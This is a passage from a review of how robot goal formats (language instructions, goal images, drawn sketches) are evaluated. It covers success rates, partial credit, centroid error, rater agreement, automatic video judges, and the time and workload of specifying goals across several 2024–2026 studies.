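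Unequal training is at least as plausible an explanation. Hindsight labelling gives every recording a goal image, while somebody has to write each language instruction. Sharing a network doesn't remove this difference, because the network can still be better trained on one format than the other.

*MolmoAct* (2025) presents a policy that people can steer by drawing a path on the camera image. It gives three reasons why steering by language alone works poorly: policies need large and varied collections of sentences paired with motions, language is vague about distances and endpoints, and policies trained on a narrow style of instruction handle unfamiliar phrasing badly. Better training data could fix the first and third problems, but the vagueness is a property of language.

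In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used AI models to expand about 38,000 ordinary task labels for recordings of the WidowX arm into nearly two million training commands. Some commands name a whole task or a subtask such as "reach for the carrot", while others describe a small motion such as "move left" or give the pixel coordinates of a path or a target point. The policy receives all of them as text, including the coordinates, and was trained on every style.

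In the test of the styles, a person watched the robot and sent it new commands at least two seconds apart, to prevent continuous steering. The robot succeeded almost every time when the person could use any style. When the person had to stick to one style, the best choice depended on the task. Paths and points worked best with unfamiliar objects, since the policy could go to the right place without knowing the object's name. Small motions worked best when the task depended on spatial relations, and they were the best single style overall. Commands that named tasks or subtasks were never the best choice, though they were reliable for the familiar parts of a job.

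"Move left" succeeded partly because the policy tended to head for an object on that side, which supplied a sensible target that the command didn't specify. The setup also raised success for every format, because the person could correct each misunderstanding as it happened. Chen and colleagues present it as an upper bound, and a user who gives one instruction without correcting the robot would do worse. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any fixed ranking of formats. The drawn line did best on Gu and colleagues' new skills, but here, with a different policy and other kinds of novelty, the best format changed from one set of tasks to the next.

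Success is even harder to attribute with Ai and colleagues' π0.7, because the instruction, the generated pictures or the policy could cause a rollout to fail.

### Judging a goal image by what the robot does with it

In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the goal image by freezing two goal-image policies, GR-MG and GHIL-Glue, and changing only the image generator. Each generator received the current camera view and an instruction, and edited the view to show the finished task. The researchers ran the policies on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, and ranked the generators by the robot's success.

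Their own method, SGE-Goal, splits the edit into three steps.

1. Existing vision models find the object to move and mark the region it occupies.
2. A small image model predicts the region it should occupy afterwards.
3. A second small model paints the finished scene using both regions, with a training penalty for changing anything outside them.

On single-step tasks with GR-MG, the better SGE-Goal version reached 73.1% success. Gemini 3 Pro Image, a far larger commercial image editor, reached 63.3%, and SGE-Goal's small open base model reached 50.3% before the extra training. On chains of five steps, SGE-Goal reached 30.9% and Gemini 4.4%.

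Chatterjee and colleagues scored the pictures on 15 qualities and checked which ones correlated with task success. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across nine generators on single-step tasks, the correlation with success was 0.98 for changing the right object, 0.92 for putting it in the right final state, and 0.03 for photorealism. The pattern also held in SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulation that imitates a real robot setup, though the correlations for the final state were lower.

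The results give three more reasons to be careful when using success to compare formats. One is that the policies often failed even with perfect goals, meaning actual images of the finished scene. Given these images, GR-MG succeeded 73.6% of the time and GHIL-Glue 39.0%.

Another is that a picture can raise success without adding any information from the user. With text alone, GR-MG succeeded on 59.0% of single-step tasks. Adding the SGE-Goal picture raised this to 73.1%. But the generator made that picture from the camera view and the text, both of which the policy already had. If $W$ is what the user wants, $T$ the text, $O$ the camera view and $\hat G$ the generated picture, then

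$$I(W; T, O, \hat G) = I(W; T, O)$$

where $I$ is the information that one thing carries about another. So the picture, like the ones π0.7 uses, can't reveal a wish that the sentence left out. The extra 14 points must come from somewhere else, most likely from what the generator had learned about how finished tasks look, and from a policy that follows pictures more easily than words.

The quality of one format can also vary more than the gap between two formats. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that visual goals beat text at every chain length, and with SGE-Goal pictures they did. But GR-MG did worse with pictures from three of the nine generators than with text alone on single-step tasks, and worse with pictures from seven of the nine on two-step chains. The choice of image generator can therefore reverse the ranking of goal images and text.

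The training confound affects the generators too, because SGE-Goal's models were trained on recordings from CALVIN, while Gemini is a general-purpose editor. On SIMPLER-Bridge, Gemini succeeded in 12 of 96 attempts (12.5%) and SGE-Goal in 10 (10.4%), a difference too small to rank them. All of these tests were run in simulation. They are good evidence for choosing an image generator by robot success instead of by how its pictures look, but success rates as low as 12.5% make differences between goals hard to detect.

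### Partial credit

Yes-or-no scoring is harsh on long tasks because it gives no credit for partial progress. One of Chen and colleagues' instructions was to put all the food in the blue pot and the stuffed toys in the tan pot. With four objects on the table, a robot that puts three in the right pots and drops the last one scores zero, the same as a robot that never moves. If the robot has an independent 80% chance of success with each object, it finishes the whole task only 41% of the time.

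Partial credit scores how much of the task the robot completed. The researchers write a rubric that divides the task into steps and give each step a weight:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the robot completed step $k$ and 0 if it didn't. Chen and colleagues used this kind of rubric, which they call task progression, for their multi-step tasks, and Zou and colleagues also report task progress. With partial credit, it usually takes fewer rollouts to detect a difference because each rollout yields several results. Those results aren't independent, though, since the steps of a rollout share a scene and one mistake often affects several of them.

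The choice of success measure can also change how large a difference looks. On five-step chains, SGE-Goal's success rate was seven times Gemini's. CALVIN studies usually also report the average number of steps a robot completes in a row. If the success rate at each chain length is the share of runs that got at least that far, this average is the sum of those rates. Chatterjee and colleagues' figures for GR-MG then come to about 2.5 steps with SGE-Goal pictures and 1.3 with Gemini's, an advantage of a little under twofold from the same rollouts.

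When comparing goal formats, separate scores for each step are more useful than a total. Suppose the rubric gives half the credit for lifting the right object and half for putting it in the right pot. A robot that puts the banana in the wrong pot scores 50%, and so does one that lifts the banana and then drops it. The first robot's policy may have misunderstood which pot the user meant, which is the kind of error a comparison of formats should measure, while the second robot only had a bad grasp. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the steered policies followed the user's input in at least 97% of interventions, while average task progress ranged from 52% to 90%.

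The experimenters also choose the weights. If a rubric gives most credit for reaching and grasping, formats that point at objects will score well even when they convey nothing about the destination. Each step is still pass or fail, so a mug placed two centimetres from the kettle earns the same credit as one placed fifteen centimetres away if the rubric counts both as "beside".

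## Measuring how closely the outcome matches the goal

Pass-or-fail scores, including the success rates that Gu and colleagues reported, can't show which goal format got the mug closer to where the user wanted it. This matters most for photographs and drawings, because their main advantage over a short sentence is that they show position.

Researchers mostly measure closeness by asking people to rate how well a rollout matches the goal, or by measuring the distance between where an object ended up and where it should have been. Sundaresan and colleagues did both when they compared sketches, goal images and language. They decided against automatic image comparison because it tends to be brittle. For example, when software compares two photographs pixel by pixel, a change in lighting can affect the result more than a mug in the wrong place.

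### Three measurements of one rollout

Sundaresan and colleagues compared their sketch policy with RT-1, which takes goals as sentences, and with a policy that takes goal images. All three were trained on the same set of about 80,000 recordings. The test covered six skills: moving one object near another, picking an object out of a drawer, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, knocking over a can or bottle, and standing one upright. Each policy attempted 15 scenes per skill, for a total of 270 rollouts.

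The ratings came from 62 unpaid people who had no expertise and did not know which policy they were watching. Between 8 and 12 of them rated each skill. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first was that the robot achieved "semantic alignment" with the goal, which they judged from the video and the written instruction. The second was that it achieved "spatial alignment", which they judged from the video next to a picture of the goal. A can standing upright at the wrong end of the counter should score high on semantic alignment and low on spatial alignment.

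The researchers also measured centroid error, the distance in pixels between the object's centre in the rollout and its centre in the goal photograph. Sundaresan and colleagues describe the procedure on their project page:

1. A person watches the recording and pauses it when the scene matches the goal. If it never does, they use the last frame.
2. They click on the centre of the object in that frame, at $(x, y)$.
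3. The same object's centre in the goal photograph is at $(x^*, y^*)$, also marked by hand.
4. The error is the distance between the two points, $e = \sqrt{(x - x^*)^2 + (y - y^*)^2}$.

They avoided object-detection software because its mistakes would have looked like mistakes by the policy.

Finally, they watched for excessive retrying, in which the robot keeps grasping and placing an object to match the goal more exactly. They give no minimum number of attempts, so whoever watched the videos had to judge what counted as excessive.

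| Test | Error, language | Error, sketch | Error, goal image | Retrying, language | Retrying, sketch | Retrying, goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Pick from drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Open drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Close drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Knock over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0% | 13% | 40% |
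| Place upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 6% | 0% | 27% |
| Move near, with distractors | – | 4.78 | 7.95 | – | 13% | 67% |
| Ambiguous language | 8.03 | 4.45 | – | 40% | 13% | – |

On the ordinary tasks in the first six rows, the sketch and goal-image policies differed by less than two pixels on every skill, and neither was consistently better. The average ratings for nearly all skills were between "agree" and "strongly agree", which left little room for one format to score higher than another. The formats differed more clearly in how often the robot retried, which the percentages put at about 20 of 90 rollouts with goal images, 5 with sketches and 1 with language.

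For the distractor test, the researchers reused the 15 "move near" scenes and added five to nine irrelevant objects. The error with goal images roughly doubled, from 3.89 to 7.95 pixels, while the error with sketches rose from 3.49 to 4.78. The goal-image policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. Raters scored the sketch policy 1.5 times as high as the goal-image policy on semantic alignment and 1.63 times as high on spatial alignment.

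This is good evidence that the sketch policy handles clutter better, but weaker evidence about the formats, because the added objects may not have been in the goal photographs. If the researchers reused the original photographs too, the goal-image policy received a picture of a clear counter when the real one was crowded. A user's photograph of their own kitchen would probably include the clutter.

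The main tests used traced sketches. Freehand drawings did much worse on "move near", with an error of 7.21 pixels compared with 3.49 for traced sketches, and raters gave them an average of about 4 out of 7, compared with nearly 7 for traced sketches. Users at home have nothing to trace, so the freehand results may be closer to what they would get, but those results come from only five scenes per skill.

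### The best frame hides later damage

Suppose the robot puts the mug in exactly the right place, then knocks it off the counter while trying to improve the placement. The annotator would pause the video before the fall and record an error near zero. If $e_t$ is the error at time $t$ and the rollout ends at time $T$, the procedure approximately measures $\min_t e_t$, which is never larger than the final error $e_T$.

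The choice of frame probably lowers the goal-image policy's error the most, because that policy retried most often. Every retry gives the object another chance to pass through the right position, and the error leaves out any damage afterwards. If the last frame had been used, the gap between sketches and goal images might well have been larger. The rating statements have a similar weakness. Raters judge whether the robot achieved alignment "during the rollout", so they could reasonably agree even after watching the robot undo that alignment.

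The retrying count recovers some of this information, but it doesn't measure how bad the damage was. Reporting both $\min_t e_t$ and $e_T$ would show how much each policy's error grew after its lowest point, and would take the annotator one more click per video. Centroid error would still cover only the object the robot was supposed to move, so neighbouring objects it knocked over on the way need a separate measure.

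### A can in the right place, lying on its side

Centroid error gave its most misleading result on the "place upright" skill, where the robot had to stand a fallen can or bottle up at a particular spot. The sketch and goal-image policies tended to move the can to the right spot but leave it on its side. RT-1 usually stood the can up but put it somewhere else. RT-1 had the highest error, at 7.84 pixels, compared with 5.08 for sketches and 4.18 for goal images, even though it was the best at standing cans up.

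A can's centre is in nearly the same place whether the can is standing or lying down, so centroid error barely reflects orientation. The failure was easy to see in the semantic ratings, and RT-1 scored significantly higher than either of the others.

Clicking on two points would also catch an orientation error. If the can is 30 pixels long and should be upright, but lies on its side with its centre in the right place, the centroid error is zero, while the top and the base are each about $\sqrt{15^2 + 15^2} \approx 21$ pixels from where they should be. However, two points would also penalise a mug whose handle faces the wrong way when the user doesn't care about the handle, so the researchers have to know what the user cares about before they can decide how many points to click.

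Sundaresan and colleagues also trained a policy that took both a sketch and a sentence. In their first demonstrations, it stood the can up in the right place. The sentence conveyed that the can should be upright and the sketch conveyed where, each supplying information the other lacked.

### Whose goal the robot is matching

Centroid error treats the object's exact position in the photograph as part of the goal. RT-1 was scored on position even though it received only a sentence such as "place the can upright", which doesn't specify one. That is fair if the user cared where the can stood but had no easy way to say so. If any spot would have done, the 7.84-pixel error doesn't measure how well the robot did what the user wanted.

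The raters compared each video with the instruction or picture on their screen, and had no user's intent to judge against either. Sundaresan and colleagues write that the evaluation is "NOT a *user study*" and describe it as a fair way of labelling rollouts. A rollout could therefore get a high spatial rating for matching a sketch, even if the sketch left out something its author wanted.

A better reference would be a set $G$ of results that the user has accepted, for example by choosing from photographs before the robot moves. The error would be the distance to the nearest accepted result:

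$$e_G = \min_{g \in G} \sqrt{(x - x_g)^2 + (y - y_g)^2}$$

With one photograph in $G$, this is the ordinary centroid error. With several, the measure no longer penalises the robot for putting the mug to the left of the kettle when the user would accept either side. The set would still have to cover what the user would accept, and people may tire of choosing photographs.

### Sentences chosen to be ambiguous

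The sketch policy had its biggest advantage over language in 15 scenes that the researchers picked because the language instructions would be hard to follow. The error was 4.45 pixels with sketches and 8.03 with language. The later manuscript, submitted to the conference, reports that sketches scored 2.33 times as high as language on semantic alignment and 2.71 times as high on spatial alignment. The first preprint gave 2.39 and 2.79, and the project page still shows rounded versions of those. The conference figures are better to cite, though the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

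The three kinds of sentence in this test posed quite different problems:

- "Move apple near orange" is ambiguous when there are several oranges on the counter. A person would also have to ask which one.
- "Move left apple near orange" is clear to a person, but RT-1's training instructions didn't include words like "left".
- "Complete the rainbow" names no objects, so the policy would have to work out from the colours on the counter what to move.

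Only the first kind is ambiguous in the ordinary sense. In the second, the sentence contains the information but the policy can't use it. The error table pools all three kinds, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from language and how much from RT-1's vocabulary. With the first two kinds, RT-1 often tried to pick up one of the objects in the sentence and then stalled, which gets a low score whichever orange the user meant.

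The test shows that sketches help when the sentence fails, but it doesn't show how often people's sentences fail. Measuring that would have required sentences that people wrote for their own purposes. A matching test for sketches would use scenes that are hard to draw, such as two cans of the same shape but different flavours, drawn in black outline.

The ratios also look more precise than they are. A scale from 1 to 7 has no true zero, so "2.71 times as high" depends on where the numbering starts. If the sketch policy averaged 6, language would have averaged about 2.2. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, those averages would be 5 and 1.2, a ratio of about 4.1. The difference, about 3.8 points, is the same on both scales, so it would be better to report.

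### How well raters agree

Ratings are only useful if different people give the same video similar scores. Several studies have now measured this for robot videos, and agreement is often high. For *BOT-Scale*, a 2026 evaluation method, eight people scored 800 videos from 1 to 5. The correlation between single raters was 0.821. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts the reliability of an average over $k$ raters from the correlation $r$ between two of them:

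$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.821$, the reliability is 0.82 for one rater, 0.93 for three and 0.97 for eight, and a ninth rater adds only 0.003. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot motions from 1 to 10, with a reliability of 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of ten. Those experts knew the outcome of each task and were told to consider completion first in ambiguous cases, which probably made it easier for them to agree.

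Agreement falls when the question is harder or the video is longer. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each guessed at their usual rates. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators checked for failures in videos from world models, programs that generate footage of what a robot might do. Their kappa fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds, and they agreed even less on how severe the failures were. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers used written criteria to sort successful rollouts into high, medium and low quality, and reached a kappa of 0.85.

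High reliability means that another group of raters would probably give similar scores, but it doesn't make up for having few rollouts. Sundaresan and colleagues compared policies with the Mann–Whitney U test, which takes every pair of ratings, one from each policy, and counts how often the first is higher. For spatial alignment in the distractor test, they report a count of $U = 22{,}233$. If the groups were equal in size, each policy must have had at least 150 ratings to produce that many pairs, but each had only 15 rollouts. The test evidently treated ten or more ratings of the same video as separate evidence.

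If those raters agreed as closely as the ones in BOT-Scale, 150 ratings of 15 videos would carry only as much information as about $150 / (1 + 9 \times 0.82) \approx 18$ independent ones. The reported probability of such a gap arising by chance, about 3 in a trillion, would therefore be far too small. The gap may still be real, since the pixel errors differ in the same direction. Using 30 rollouts with four raters each would be better than 15 rollouts with eight.

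Separate questions can also be more informative than an overall score. For *VABench* (2026), three annotators judged episodes on nine criteria. More than 1,100 episodes met the criteria for finding the right target and choosing the right kind of manipulation but still failed the task, probably during execution.

### Automatic judges

A vision-language model can judge the video instead, using a written instruction and some of the frames. *RoboJev* (Josef Chen, 2026) presents an open model that judges a rollout in about a quarter of a second, for roughly 19 cents per thousand rollouts, excluding the cost of processing the video. At that price, a study could afford to judge the hundreds of rollouts needed to detect small differences between formats.

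The accuracy of these judges varies a lot with the setting:

| Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev, familiar robot model | Success labels, 268 rollouts | 95.2% balanced accuracy |
| RoboJev, unfamiliar labs and robots | Success labels, 459 rollouts | 78.2% balanced accuracy |
| GPT-5, in *OSCAR* (2026) | Human labels, 100 real-robot clips | 78% agreement |
| GPT-5.4, in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) | Simulator labels, 256 clips | 81.6% agreement |
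| Judge in *PROVE* (2026) | Human labels, simulated mobile robots | 96.8% agreement |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge recognises. The drop from 95.2% to 78.2% is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use RoboJev in a new lab. Chen's extra robot training didn't help there, since the model he started from scored 79.4% on the same videos.

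Some errors in such comparisons come from the labels. For PROVE, people who didn't know either verdict reviewed 8,677 rollouts where the judge disagreed with the simulator's built-in success check, and they sided with the judge 8,280 times. This suggests the simulator's check is poor, but the review left out rollouts where the judge and the simulator agreed and both were wrong. Human labels have limits too. *SafeStage* (2026) warns that brief contacts and small changes in a scene can be hard to see on video.

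Even a judge with no preference for any format makes the formats harder to tell apart. The GPT-5 judge in OSCAR recognised 66% of real successes and 90% of real failures. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the judge reports

$$0.66\,p + 0.10\,(1 - p)$$

The cheap judge measures true rates of 50% and 60% as 38% and 43.6%, which shrinks a 10-point gap to 5.6 points. Detecting that gap would take about 1,200 rollouts per format, compared with about 385 with a perfect judge. The cheap judge may still be worth using, but only if rollouts are also cheap, and they are not on a real robot.

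The judge's errors do more harm if they depend on the format. Suppose two formats both succeed half the time, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of failures with each, but it recognises 66% of the successes with one and 80% with the other, perhaps because one policy tends to leave its arm in front of the object. The reported rates would be 38% and 45%, and the study would find a difference that doesn't exist. Researchers can check for this by having people label a random sample of rollouts from each format and calculating the judge's error rates for each. Asking a second model is a weaker check. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models score the same frames with the same prompt and kept the two that agreed best, but even those agreed only moderately.

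An automatic judge would fix the "upright" failure, since a model given the instruction "place the can upright" can detect that the can is lying on its side. RoboJev also requires success at the end of the attempt, so a mug that reached the right place and then fell would count as a failure. But it outputs the probability of success, not the distance from the goal. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) trained a judge to give graded scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.76 with human scores on more than 5,000 videos. These scores are useful for ranking methods but too coarse to distinguish an error of two centimetres from one of five.

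Neither kind of score settles whose goal the outcome should match. RoboJev checks the video against a written instruction, so a study of goal formats that used it would judge the sketch policy against a sentence. Placing the apple near any orange would satisfy "move apple near orange". Some videos also don't show enough to judge the outcome. Chen asked one person to label 200 clips from public datasets and left 65 out of the accuracy figures because they were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure.

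A judge for this purpose would need as input the results the user accepts and the views the user would have had. The natural test would be to have participants state their wishes in advance, show them the rollouts, and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. None of these studies ran that test. They report agreement with annotators or simulator rules instead.

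## Measuring specification time and effort

Success rates and distances from the goal don't measure how long a person takes to specify the goal. Moving a mug across a counter by hand takes a few seconds, so a goal format that takes two minutes to use is a poor choice for that job, however precisely the robot places the mug. In most robot tests so far, researchers or their annotators prepared the specifications, and the time they took did not affect the scores.

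### What the clock should include

Specification time is how long a person takes to produce and correct a specification. The work can also include learning the interface and moving physical objects. Researchers start and stop timing at different points, so two published times for the same format can differ even when people worked equally fast.

*Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested Tabula, a tablet program in which the user speaks a command and draws the robot's route on a map. The 21 participants went through 26 minutes of tutorial videos, with practice exercises, before the first task, and eleven still described a gap between understanding the rules and using them. Leaving the tutorial out of the measured time is fair for someone who instructs the robot every day, but it greatly underestimates the time needed by someone who does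 it once.

Counting strokes or clicks can't replace timing, because composing a specification also includes thinking. In *Sketch Bug* (2026), a study of software debugging, people averaged 23.8 strokes when they sketched commands and 60.1 clicks and keypresses when they used a mouse and keyboard. Yet sketching took 6.05 minutes, compared with 5.20 for mouse and keyboard, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

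Corrections are easy to undercount. *Sketching Robot Programs On the Fly* (Porfirio, Stegner and colleagues, 2023) reports that people took 67.4 seconds on average to specify a task. That average comes from five people using an early prototype that accepted only speech. They undid a command or started over about 1.5 times per task, often because the software had misheard them. The finished system, Tabula, added sketching, but Porfirio and colleagues had not yet tested it with users.

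The average also leaves out one task that a participant never finished. Five people did three tasks each, for a total of 15, with a limit of three minutes per task. Counting the unfinished task at 180 seconds would raise the average to about 75 seconds. The change is small here, but timing only finished tasks can make a format look fast even when people often fail to finish with it.

Reported demonstration times can also understate the time people spent. *COBALT* (2026), in which people steer robots with a smartphone, reports 764 demonstrations from 18 people as 6.77 "successful hours", or about 32 seconds per demonstration. The word "successful" suggests that the total excludes the time participants spent on failed attempts.

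Physical work matters most for goal images, because the user has to arrange the scene, photograph it, and then put everything back so that the robot has something to do. This is worthwhile only for a user who needs the same result repeatedly. None of the user studies in this section timed people arranging a scene for a photograph.

### Asking people how hard it was

Two formats can take the same time and still differ in how tiring they are. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they performed. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of hospital infusion pumps, describes a version in which each answer runs from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher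 score is worse on all six scales.

The original scoring has a second step. The participant looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of dimensions and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. If $r_i$ is the rating for dimension $i$ and $w_i$ is the number of times the person picked it, the score is

$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Most researchers now skip the pairwise comparisons and take the unweighted average of the six ratings, called the raw TLX. This is quicker, but it gives physical demand the same weight for someone typing at a desk as for someone moving a robot arm by hand.

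An average workload score can also hide a trade-off. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot arm. Guiding the arm by hand scored 1.71 out of 7 for mental demand, against 3.86 for a joystick, but the joystick had the lowest physical demand of the three, at 1.57. Someone with weak arms would care more about physical demand than about the average. The study also used a modified questionnaire, with five questions on a scale from 1 to 7 and none about time pressure. Such changes are common and make workload scores hard to compare between studies.

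The System Usability Scale, or SUS, asks about the interface more than the task. People rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the formula reverses the even ones:

$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left(\sum_{i\ \text{odd}} (x_i - 1) + \sum_{i\ \text{even}} (5 - x_i)\right)$$

Scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. Stegner and colleagues describe Tabula's 69.9 as "good", and *ImageInThat* labels a score of 61.75 "marginal". One step on one statement is worth 2.5 points, so a 25-point difference between two interfaces is an average difference of one step per statement.

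Questionnaire results suggest that drawing is not easy for everyone. *Comparative Evaluation of an XR Pen-based Control Interface* (2026) tested four ways to direct a mobile robot. A pen used with a mixed-reality headset had the lowest average score on the System Usability Scale (SUS), at 56.25, compared with 68.50 for a standard desktop program and 77.00 for handheld motion controllers, though no two methods differed significantly. The pen's scores had a standard deviation of almost 27 points, so some participants evidently found it much easier to use than others did.

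Both questionnaires record what people felt, so a user who forgot to mention the mug's handle would probably still report low effort and high satisfaction.

### Editing a picture against typing instructions

In the *ImageInThat* prototype, the user drags objects around a picture of a kitchen and clicks on cabinets to open or close them. Each change adds a step to a timeline. The user study compared the prototype, without its language features, with a version in which people typed each step into the same kind of timeline. Ten participants used both versions, in varied order, for four simulated kitchen tasks: storing pantry items, sorting fruit, cooking a stir-fry and washing dishes.

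| Average | Editing pictures | Typing text |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 110.8 s | 363.9 s |
| Errors per task | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps per task | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that a robot would understand (1–7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |
| System Usability Scale | 87.75 | 61.75 |

Based on the averages, editing pictures took about 70% less time ($1 - 110.8/363.9 \approx 0.70$), but *ImageInThat* reports a saving of 64.8% without explaining the figure. The researchers may have calculated a percentage for each task and then averaged the percentages. For example, if typing takes 100 seconds on one task and 500 on another, and editing takes 50 and 100, the savings are 50% and 80%, which average 65%, but the combined time falls by 75%. Either figure is defensible if a paper says which one it reports.

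The total number of errors didn't differ significantly between pictures and text. People who typed left out more steps, and the researchers suggest that seeing the kitchen after each change helped people editing pictures keep track. The other two kinds of error were extra steps and steps that participants split up unnecessarily. The paper gives the same averages for both, 0.29 with pictures and 0.26 with text, but with those figures the three kinds don't add up to the totals. Subtracting the missing steps and one of these pairs from the totals leaves 0.71 for pictures and 0.29 for text. One pair is therefore probably a copying mistake, and participants probably added more unneeded steps when editing pictures. The researchers also report this in their discussion and attribute it to how little effort it takes to add a step.

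The gain in confidence is large, but no robot carried out the participants' instructions, so the study can't show whether that confidence was justified.

The researchers describe the result as the best case for image editing and the worst case for text. Participants had to spell out every step for one object at a time, because many current robots work that way. Someone who could type "wash the dishes" and leave a language model to break it into steps would have finished much sooner. The text version also gave no updated picture of the kitchen, which one participant compared to playing blindfolded chess, so the result reflects the lack of feedback as much as the use of language. The researchers also chose tasks with duplicate objects and exact placements, which are hard to describe in words.

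Before anyone can edit a picture, software has to find the objects and prepare images of the kitchen with its doors open and closed. This can take minutes, which the measured editing times don't include. Editing saved about 253 seconds per task, so a user who waited longer than that for the preparation would lose the whole saving on a single task. In a kitchen where the robot works every day, the total time saved probably exceeds the preparation time.

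*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) found similar results on effort in map-making software. People reported a markedly lower workload when they could edit a map both by hand and with typed instructions than when they could only type. Adding typed instructions to hand editing made no measurable difference to workload. If this carries over to robots, much of the effort of specifying a goal comes from having to describe things one could point at.

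### Drawing a path against steering the robot

*L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) teaches a robot from drawings. A person draws the robot's path on a picture of the workspace and marks where the gripper should turn, open or close. Software then moves the object to a new place in the picture, and the person draws again. Another program turns the flat drawings into three-dimensional motions. The researchers train a policy on these motions, then use a few demonstrations on the real robot to correct for what the drawings leave out.

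Twelve people who had never used the drawing interfaces taught two tasks, putting a block in a bin and scooping with a spoon. They had five minutes to practise with each method. With a joystick, each person gave five demonstrations per task. With L2D2, each person made four drawings and one joystick demonstration per task. The researchers combined everyone's data and trained one set of policies per method, so the success rates are for policies trained on 60 demonstrations per task, rather than on one person's five.

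Joystick and L2D2 policies had similar success, with no significant difference on either task. But with ten test rollouts per task, a moderate gap could easily go undetected. The time saving was clearer. Mehta and colleagues report that L2D2 took less than 75% as long as the joystick, that people made about 20 drawings in the time of 10 physical demonstrations, and that 100 demonstrations would take novices 20 minutes less.

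These figures give a rough estimate of how long each demonstration and drawing takes. If a drawing takes half as long as a joystick demonstration, four drawings and one joystick demonstration take 60% as long as five joystick demonstrations. The 20 minutes saved per 100 would then be 40% of the joystick time, so 100 joystick demonstrations would take 50 minutes, or 30 seconds each, and a drawing would take 15 seconds.

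It isn't clear how much of that saving comes from drawing. Before each joystick demonstration, the participant had to walk over and move the block or bowl by hand, whereas L2D2 moved the object in the picture automatically. If moving the object by hand took 10 of the 30 seconds, steering took 20, so drawing saved 5 seconds and the automatic reset saved 10. If it took 15, drawing and steering were equally fast, and the whole saving came from the reset.

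The other two drawing methods in the study don't settle this. One was a simplified version of RT-Trajectory, and the other asked for a drawing on each of two camera views. Both needed the same manual resets and took longer than L2D2, but they also required extra work, either setting heights or drawing everything twice. Participants particularly disliked setting heights, which they found unclear, so the height labels that helped Gu and colleagues' policy with chairs are a burden for newcomers.

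Mehta and colleagues think the resets are why participants rated L2D2 as less effort. Participants found it about as easy and intuitive as the joystick, and eight of the twelve preferred drawing. Separating the effect of drawing from the effect of resets would take four conditions, with drawing and steering each tested both with manual resets and with an assistant who moves the objects. An assistant is unrealistic in a home, but here it would show how much effort drawing itself saves.

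The result also depends heavily on the kind of demonstration the drawing is compared with. Vanc and colleagues timed eight people teaching three tasks in three ways, then had the robot repeat each recorded motion.

| Task | Guiding the arm by hand | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a peg | 17.4 s, 88.0% | 26.1 s, 99.2% | 38.2 s, 92.7% |
| Touch a point with a probe | 19.5 s, 83.0% | 39.2 s, 80.3% | 41.6 s, 72.2% |
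| Wrap a cable | 24.0 s, 58.1% | 65.3 s, 53.1% | 74.8 s, 48.8% |

Each cell gives the average length of a demonstration and the share of repeats that succeeded. Guiding the arm by hand was always fastest, and wrapping a cable took almost three times as long with the joystick. L2D2's comparison used a joystick, so some of its advantage might disappear against people who guided the arm by hand, though they would still have to move the objects.

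*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) notes that published results for steering hardware establish no common ranking of precision or ease of use. It also cites a sketch interface for a mobile robot that caused less workload than moving the robot along one axis at a time. Axis-by-axis control is easy to beat, so this comparison gives little evidence about whether sketches are better than a short sentence.

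### Different people with the same format

*AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested one goal format with different groups of people. Users drew on a photograph from the robot's camera to show where it should mop a floor or wipe a table, and most could add a few words. The 32 participants included elderly adults, people with little technical experience, a control group and people asked to use only sketches, as someone who cannot speak might. After a tutorial, the researchers timed each participant from the presentation of the task until the participant confirmed the instruction.

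| Group | People | Specification time | Attempts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7 | 49.8 s | 1.2 | 96.4% |
| Sketches only | 8 | 55.1 s | 1.3 | 93.8% |
| Elderly | 10 | 62.5 s | 1.5 | 90.0% |
| Little technical experience | 7 | 68.3 s | 1.7 | 85.7% |

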